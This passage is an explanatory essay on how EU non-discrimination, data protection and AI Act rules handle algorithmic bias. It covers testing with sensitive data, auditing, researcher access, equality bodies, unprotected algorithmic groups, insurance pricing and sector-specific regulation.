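The law's rules are also vague, because they have to work for hospitals, shops and tax offices. Lawmakers therefore do not have to rewrite them for every new technology, but a developer cannot tell from the word "fairly" how large a gap in approval rates between groups is acceptable.

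Some decisions are also very hard to explain, especially when a system has analysed large amounts of data. Since the Austrian case, complexity no longer excuses an organisation from explaining a decision, but a simple explanation can leave out important factors. Suppose a woman would have got a loan if she had earned €200 more a month, or if she had lived in another district. If the bank truthfully mentions her income but not her address, she will not learn that her address also counted against her.

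The GDPR restricts the use of sensitive data partly to prevent discrimination, but the restriction also makes discrimination harder to detect.

### Using sensitive data to test for bias

The GDPR in principle forbids organisations to use special categories of data, such as ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. In *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht*, a Dutch article on the tension between non-discrimination law and data protection law, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) discuss how this affects the testing of AI. They imagine an employer whose software selects the 50 best applications from thousands. Half of the applicants have an immigrant background, but at a quick glance all 50 selected applicants seem to be white Dutch people. If background made no difference to the selection, the chance of this would be at most 0.5⁵⁰, which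 is less than one in a quadrillion.

The employer needs to investigate, but a proper test requires data on the applicants' ethnicity, which the employer usually may not collect or infer from other data. The GDPR has narrow exceptions, for instance for explicit consent and substantial public interest. But a job applicant may not feel free to refuse consent, and the public interest exception requires a basis in EU or national law, which did not exist when the two scholars wrote. They conclude that the GDPR prohibits such tests in most circumstances, though some non-discrimination lawyers have suggested otherwise.

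Sex and age are not special categories, so a bank can compare its approval rates for men and women without needing an exception. The problem arises mainly for ethnicity, religion, disability and sexual orientation.

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius examine arguments for and against a new exception. One argument for it is that an organisation can hardly correct a bias it cannot measure. One argument against it is that a file of people's ethnicity or sexual orientation can leak, and someone can use it to discriminate. As early as 1973, the Council of Europe recommended that organisations generally not record information that might lead to unfair discrimination.

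The EU created an exception in Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which allowed providers of high-risk systems (the organisations that develop them or have them developed) to use special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The exception did not cover a bank that bought its software from another company, or the provider of a system that was not high-risk.

On 27 July 2026, article 4a replaced it with a wider exception. The amended text, marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems. These newly covered organisations can use the exception only if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

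All of them must meet the same conditions. An organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose. It must secure and pseudonymise the sensitive data, restrict and document access, and record why it needed the data. It may not share the data with other parties, and must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

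While lawmakers were negotiating article 4a, the EU's data protection authorities objected to a looser standard of necessity in the Commission's proposal. They also wanted to limit the wider exception to cases where bias could have sufficiently serious effects. The final text requires strict necessity for every system, but any likely "negative impact on fundamental rights" can be enough for the wider exception.

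Breeze, the dating app that could not measure how its algorithm treated dark-skinned users, might now be able to do so. It would still have to collect data on ethnicity, which users might not want to give to a dating app. Inferring ethnicity from their photographs would be legally risky, because article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to categorise individuals by race, with an exemption for labelling lawfully acquired datasets. Article 4a also does not require a company like Breeze to test for bias.

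The safeguards may also make outside scrutiny harder. If no other party is allowed access to the data, an independent auditor may be unable to repeat a company's test. Once the company has deleted the data, a court cannot check the result.

### Auditable systems and access to code

Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests that the law could limit public bodies to algorithmic systems that experts can audit and that have undergone a proper risk assessment. Lawmakers could consider the same requirements for private-sector decisions about insurance, credit or jobs. He notes that the EU already requires some trading algorithms used by investment firms to be interpretable. Auditing takes considerable expertise, and he leaves open who should do it.

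The AI Act now requires something similar for high-risk systems, whose providers must keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. Under article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation they need for their work. If the documentation does not show whether someone has broken the law, they can ask the regulator that enforces the Act to organise a technical test of the system. A test could be valuable because a provider's documents may not include results for the group an equality body is worried about. But lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so articles 77 and 86 will probably achieve little at first.

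Zuiderveen Borgesius also suggests extending freedom of information laws to the code of public-sector algorithms, so that journalists and researchers can examine it. The EU has not adopted such a rule for national authorities, and member states largely set their own freedom of information laws.

At St George's, where the bias was in the program's weightings, reading the code would have been enough to find it. As Zuiderveen Borgesius notes, citing other researchers, code is most useful to an auditor who has a clear question and a standard to measure the system against. But it often reveals little about a system's effects. Suppose a bank's program approves everyone with a score above 600. An auditor can read that rule without learning how many women score below 600. With machine learning, the code may mainly describe how the system learns, while the system's decisions depend on the training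 data and the weights derived from them. An auditor therefore has to run the system on realistic cases or examine its past decisions, as ProPublica did with COMPAS.

Similarly, under article 74 of the AI Act, the regulator can demand the source code of a high-risk system only if it needs the code to check compliance and if tests and documentation have not been enough.

### Researchers' access to company data

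Trade secrets, intellectual property and companies' terms and conditions can prevent outsiders from studying an algorithm. Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests the law might need better exceptions for research and could require companies to disclose certain information to researchers on request. He adds that lawmakers would have to balance transparency against privacy and commercial interests.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (2022) comes closest to this proposal. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can apply to a national regulator for internal data to study the serious risks these services create for society, including discrimination. The regulator checks, among other things, that the researchers are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. A company can ask for changes to a request that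 would expose trade secrets, but it must propose another way of providing suitable data.

Global Witness had to buy advertisements to find out who Facebook's algorithm would show them to. With internal data, researchers could study the audiences of many real job advertisements and look for the cause of any imbalance. However, article 40 does not apply to banks, employers, public authorities or an app as small as Breeze. Researchers who want to study a bank's credit software still mostly depend on the bank's cooperation.

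### Stronger equality bodies

Zuiderveen Borgesius wants equality bodies and data protection authorities to have enough power to investigate and enforce the law, and enough money to hire technical experts. Directives 2024/1499 and 2024/1500 now set minimum standards for equality bodies throughout the EU. Member states must guarantee these bodies' independence, give them the staff, technology and money they need, and allow them to investigate suspected discrimination and take part in court cases. According to the preamble, equality bodies should have access to people who can assess whether automated systems comply with non-discrimination law.

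Member states had to turn the directives into national law by 19 June 2026, and the Commission has started infringement proceedings against states that missed the deadline. Even if every state complies, large differences between countries will remain, because the directives do not prescribe a budget or a number of technical experts. Each state can also choose whether its equality body issues binding decisions or only opinions, so the Netherlands can keep its system of non-binding opinions.

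## Distinctions outside the protected grounds and the case for sector-specific rules

Better inspection and stronger equality bodies help only when there is a rule to enforce. Many non-discrimination statutes cover a fixed set of protected grounds, but an algorithm can sort people by other traits. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the hypothetical example of an online shop that finds that people who use a certain web browser are willing to pay more, and raises its prices for them. If the browser is not a proxy for a protected ground, non-discrimination law does not apply.

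He also gives the example of home insurance. Someone in a poor neighbourhood with many burglaries may pay a higher premium because a burglary there is more likely. If poor neighbourhoods generally have more burglaries, poor people pay more on average for the same cover. The EU directives do not protect them, because poverty is not a protected ground.

In another example, a lender's model predicts that 80% of the people in a certain postcode pay their bills late, so the lender refuses them all. If 1,000 of them apply, the lender turns away 800 who would have paid late and mistakenly turns away 200 who would have paid on time.

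These examples are invented, but similar things have happened. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* describes an American online shop that charged more in the countryside, where the nearest competitor could be hours away. Rural Americans are on average poorer than those in large cities, so poorer customers paid more, though the shop probably did not intend this. In 2020, most online shops did not seem to adjust prices for individual customers, but a shop can hide the practice, for instance by emailing each customer a different discount.

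### The electricity deposit

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius use a longer hypothetical to work out what can be unfair about such distinctions. An electricity company looks at customers who drive a certain car model, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987. Over the past five years, 5% of them disappeared with an unpaid debt, on average €1,000. The company now asks everyone in this group for a €1,000 deposit, while other customers pay €100.

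The expected loss per customer in the group is 0.05 × €1,000 = €50, so the deposit is twenty times the expected loss. Reliable customers would presumably get their deposit back, so it would cost them less than a €1,000 fee. But they have to pay it first, and people without savings may not be able to.

The two scholars assume that the group has the same share of women and of each ethnicity as the whole country, so the deposit does not single out a protected group. They admit that this is far-fetched. They also assume that the group has the same mix of ages as the country, which is impossible for people born within seven years of each other. This error has little effect on the argument, because the EU directives prohibit age discrimination only in employment.

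One complaint about the deposit is that it can deepen inequality. If most people in the group are poor, the customers who can least afford a deposit pay ten times as much as everyone else. A bank with the same data might also charge them more interest. This added inequality would be a problem even if the company used an obviously relevant criterion, such as income, and could predict perfectly who would leave a debt.

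A rich customer could still complain that the criteria seem irrelevant. People may accept that a company checks their salary, but may not see what their car has to do with their electricity bill. Some Dutch insurers charged more for car insurance if a customer's house number included a letter, such as 4A or 20C. Presumably these addresses correlated with accidents, and an insurer does not need to know why as long as the correlation is reliable.

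The company can also be wrong about individuals. In the example, Alice belongs to the group but has never missed a payment. Even if the 5% figure is right for the group, the company asks 19 reliable customers for the large deposit for every one who will leave a debt. Better data can reduce such mistakes, but no realistic method can eliminate them, and human loan officers make them too. The mistakes are therefore a weak reason to ban a practice, though they are a good reason to let Alice show her payment record.

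Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius stress that, in practice, groups like this one often overlap with protected groups. People with an immigrant background are often poorer than others, so higher prices for poor people affect them more. Models also tend to make more mistakes about minorities, because there is less data about them. The ban on indirect discrimination may then apply.

Zuiderveen Borgesius (2026) illustrates this with the American tutoring company Princeton Review in a set of lecture slides, *Equality, artificial intelligence, algorithms and automated decisions*. The company charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for one online course, depending on the customer's postcode. ProPublica found that Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to get a higher price. According to the slides, whether European law would forbid this depends on factors such as the type of product and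 the size of the price difference.

### Closed and semi-closed lists

The EU directives have closed lists of grounds, which courts cannot extend. The Employment Equality Directive, for example, covers only religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights and article 21 of the EU Charter have semi-closed lists. They forbid discrimination on "any ground such as" the ones they name, so courts can add others. Both also name property and social origin, which Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius think courts could use to protect poor people. The 2020 article was therefore too categorical in stating that financial status is not a protected characteristic.

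Neither provision helps the electricity company's customers much. The Convention binds private firms only indirectly, and article 21 of the Charter applies only to the implementation of EU law.

Laws also differ in the exceptions they allow. A closed system allows only the exceptions listed in the law, while an open system allows any exception with an objective justification. A semi-closed system lists some acceptable reasons and leaves room for others.

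| | Grounds | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| EU directives, direct discrimination | Closed | Closed (semi-closed for age) |
| EU directives, indirect discrimination | Closed | Open |
| Article 14 of the Convention and article 21 of the Charter | Semi-closed | Open |
| Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, preference in theory | Semi-closed | Semi-closed |
| Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, preference for AI | Semi-closed | Open |

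In theory, the two scholars prefer semi-closed lists of both grounds and exceptions. An elected parliament chooses the examples, which gives companies and courts some guidance, and courts can add to them as society changes. Closed lists of exceptions are so rigid that even the bodies applying them look for ways around them. For example, Dutch equal treatment law had no exception for public health when blood banks excluded sexually active gay men because of the risk of HIV. The Dutch equality body of the time treated the exclusion as a distinction based on sexual behaviour, and so as indirect discrimination, which allowed it to accept the public health justification.

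For AI, they change half of this answer by letting an organisation offer any reasonable justification, because they think no parliament could foresee the acceptable reasons for everything from predictive policing to online prices. They want national lawmakers to adopt a general clause of this kind, which people could invoke directly against companies as well as public authorities. Existing laws would remain, with the clause as a safety net. The electricity company would have to justify its deposit, and a judge might ask why an expected loss of €50 requires a deposit of €1,000.

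This flexibility would reduce legal certainty. With a closed list, a company knows in advance which grounds it must avoid. Under the proposed clause, customers could challenge many more distinctions, and courts might take years to settle which are acceptable. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius accept that their system would not create much certainty. The clause would also extend the open-ended test for justification, which Zuiderveen Borgesius had criticised in the 2020 article, to many more decisions.

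It is also uncertain how many new groups the courts would add. They use the named grounds as a benchmark, and the European Court of Human Rights does not treat every difference between people as an "other status". Unlike owning a certain model of car, poverty resembles the named grounds in some ways, since poor people may face stigma and exclusion.

### Wachter's alternative

In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, Wachter reaches a similar conclusion about the courts but proposes a different solution. She is concerned with two kinds of "algorithmic groups". Some are easy to understand but have no legal protection, such as dog owners or video gamers. Others make no sense to a human, because a system forms them from data such as mouse movements or the pixels in a picture.

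Wachter examines why the law protects some groups and not others. Members may be unable to change the characteristic they share, it may be irrelevant to the decision, the group may have a history of oppression, or society may recognise it as a group with its own identity. Algorithmic groups usually fail most of these tests. For example, people who move their mouse in a certain way have no history of oppression as a group.

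Wachter argues that the law should protect algorithmic groups even though they fall outside the protected grounds, because their members can lose the same things as members of protected groups, such as a loan or a job. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI creates unintuitive and unconventional groups to make life changing decisions* gives the example of a job applicant who is less successful because she uses Internet Explorer or Safari. She could easily switch browsers, but if she doesn't know that it matters, she has in practice as little control over this criterion as over her ethnicity. Wachter calls this artificial immutability and attributes it to five features of algorithmic groups: they can be opaque, vague, unstable, involuntary and invisible, or without any equivalent in social life. In her view, a good criterion is stable, transparent, empirically coherent, and ethically and normatively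 acceptable.

This theory suits the browser example better than a semi-closed list does, because the applicant does not have to show that browser users resemble an ethnic or religious group. It suits the home insurance example less well, because a customer may know that she pays more because of local burglaries, and her complaint is that she is poor and cannot afford to move. The theory may also prohibit too much. Wachter writes that AI makes her criteria "effectively impossible to meet in practice", so a law that strictly required them could rule out many useful systems, including some that are fairer than the people they replace.

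Wachter also thinks that the groups algorithms create can rarely be linked to protected groups in practice, whereas Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the two kinds of group cannot be neatly separated. If links are common, better enforcement of the existing ban on discrimination would solve more of the problem. To find out how common they are, researchers would need the sensitive data that organisations often lack.

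### Three questions, applied to insurance

In the 2020 article, Zuiderveen Borgesius recommends separate rules for each sector. The general clause he proposed two years later is compatible with such rules if it covers what they miss. But he left the clause's exceptions open because he considered the uses of AI too varied for one list, which is also a reason to write a separate list for each sector.

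He suggests that lawmakers ask three questions about a sector:

1. Which rules apply, and what are they for?
2. What risks does algorithmic decision-making bring?
3. Given the purpose of the rules, should the law change?

The answers vary because the same mistake can have very different consequences. In criminal law, a false positive can lead to an arrest, and the rules have to protect the presumption of innocence. In advertising, a wrong prediction often means only that someone sees an irrelevant advertisement.

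The article does not examine a whole sector in detail, but Zuiderveen Borgesius has since done so for insurance. Van Bekkum, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Heskes (2024) explain in *AI, insurance, discrimination and unfair differentiation* that an insurer puts each customer in a risk pool of similar people and bases the premium on that pool's past claims. In their example, a driver with a light car pays a low premium because light cars cause less damage, but an older driver with the same car pays more because older drivers have more accidents. Insurers are largely free to choose their criteria, though the EU's Court of Justice ruled out different premiums for men and women in *Test-Achats* (2011).

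The purpose of insurance is to spread losses, and sorting customers too finely defeats that purpose. Suppose 900 drivers have expected claims of €200 a year and 100 have expected claims of €1,200 (the numbers are invented). An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge everyone €300, before costs and profit. If it can tell them apart, it can charge €200 and €1,200, and some of the 100 may be unable to afford insurance. Careful drivers can reasonably say the second system is fairer to them. But if the risky drivers are mostly poor, more accurate predictions make inequality worse.

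Van Bekkum and colleagues describe two trends that could increase such sorting. In data-intensive underwriting, insurers use AI to analyse more data and new types of data, such as bank records or web searches. In behaviour-based insurance, they monitor individual customers, for example with a tracker in the car, and give discounts for safe driving. Data-intensive underwriting has spread slowly in Europe, partly because of data protection and non-discrimination law, and Dutch insurers doubted that social media data would be very useful.

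Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues (2025), in *Discrimination and AI in Insurance*, asked 999 Dutch adults what they thought of such practices. Respondents rated short descriptions on a five-point scale, with 3 as neutral. Of the kinds of data they were asked about, they found only driving behaviour recorded by a tracker and the car's maximum speed relatively fair. They disliked a life insurance discount for walking more than 10,000 steps a day, and insurance open only to certain groups, whether lawyers or unemployed people. A Dutch insurer, Promovendum, does market its policies to people with higher education, because they make fewer claims.

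The survey included a version of the article's burglary example and mentioned that poorer people would pay more on average. Respondents gave this example an average fairness score of about 1.8. Those who saw more logic in the practices also found them fairer, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation is so high that many respondents may have understood "logical" and "fair" as almost the same question, so it does not show that insurers could make the use of house numbers acceptable by explaining it. The sample was not fully representative, and people may still buy a cheap policy that they call unfair.

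Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues leave open whether insurance needs its own rules on AI. They think current law offers at most limited protection against these kinds of unfairness, but they do not want lawmakers to ban everything people dislike.

Lawmakers could ban certain criteria, and the Dutch House of Representatives has looked into protecting characteristics such as income. Van Bekkum objects in Radboud University's *Consumers consider price discrimination by insurers to be unfair* that this only treats the symptoms, because an algorithm will always find other characteristics. An insurer that may not use house numbers could use something else that correlates with them. A limit on the gap between the highest and lowest premiums would be harder to evade, but careful customers would pay more. Lawmakers can use the three questions to identify this choice, but not to decide how much careful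 customers should pay for others.

### The AI Act

Zuiderveen Borgesius compares algorithms with the industrial revolution. He argues that no single statute could have regulated that either, and that countries needed different laws for safety at work, consumer protection and the environment. The comparison supports having several laws, but not necessarily one for each sector, because his examples are mostly laws against a type of harm, wherever it occurs. Environmental law, for instance, applies to farms as well as factories, and safety at work matters in both.

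Four years after the article, the EU adopted the AI Act, a single regulation for all sectors. But the Act imposes almost no duties on a chess computer, the article's example of a system with few risks. Its main duties concern high-risk systems, many of which it lists by field, such as education, employment and policing. In finance, the list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or calculate their credit scores, unless they are used to detect fraud, and systems that assess risks and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

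The duties for these listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

The list covers only some of the examples. A machine-learning model that led a bank to refuse everyone in a postcode would be high-risk, though a simple program that only follows human-written rules may not count as AI under the Act. The electricity deposit would probably be covered if the company used AI to predict unpaid debts, because the Act's preamble mentions that credit scores can determine access to electricity. Home insurance, car insurance based on house numbers, and prices based on a customer's browser are not on the list.

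Even for the listed uses, the duties mainly concern how organisations build, document and supervise a system. Providers must check their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law already prohibits. A life insurer that found that people with even house numbers die younger could document this, have an employee supervise the system, and probably still charge those people more. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues conclude that the Act does not ban or clearly regulate the insurance practices they studied, even in life and health insurance.

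The Act therefore follows his advice in selecting uses field by field, but departs from it by giving recruiters and life insurers largely the same duties. There is a good case for shared duties, because testing and documentation are useful in any sector. But the Act does not settle whether poor people should pay more for insurance, which is a question specific to that sector. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive is closer to his advice. It requires lenders to base credit checks on relevant financial information, such as income and expenses, and bars them from taking information from social networks.

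Zuiderveen Borgesius has held the same view since the AI Act was adopted. In the slides for an April 2026 lecture, he recommends strictly enforcing non-discrimination law, data protection law and the AI Act in the short term. In the longer term, he thinks sector-specific rules may be needed, and he notes as an example that many current statutes don't protect poor people. At the time of the lecture, the Act's high-risk duties were due to start that August. They were later postponed, so regulators cannot enforce them against banks and insurers until December 2027.
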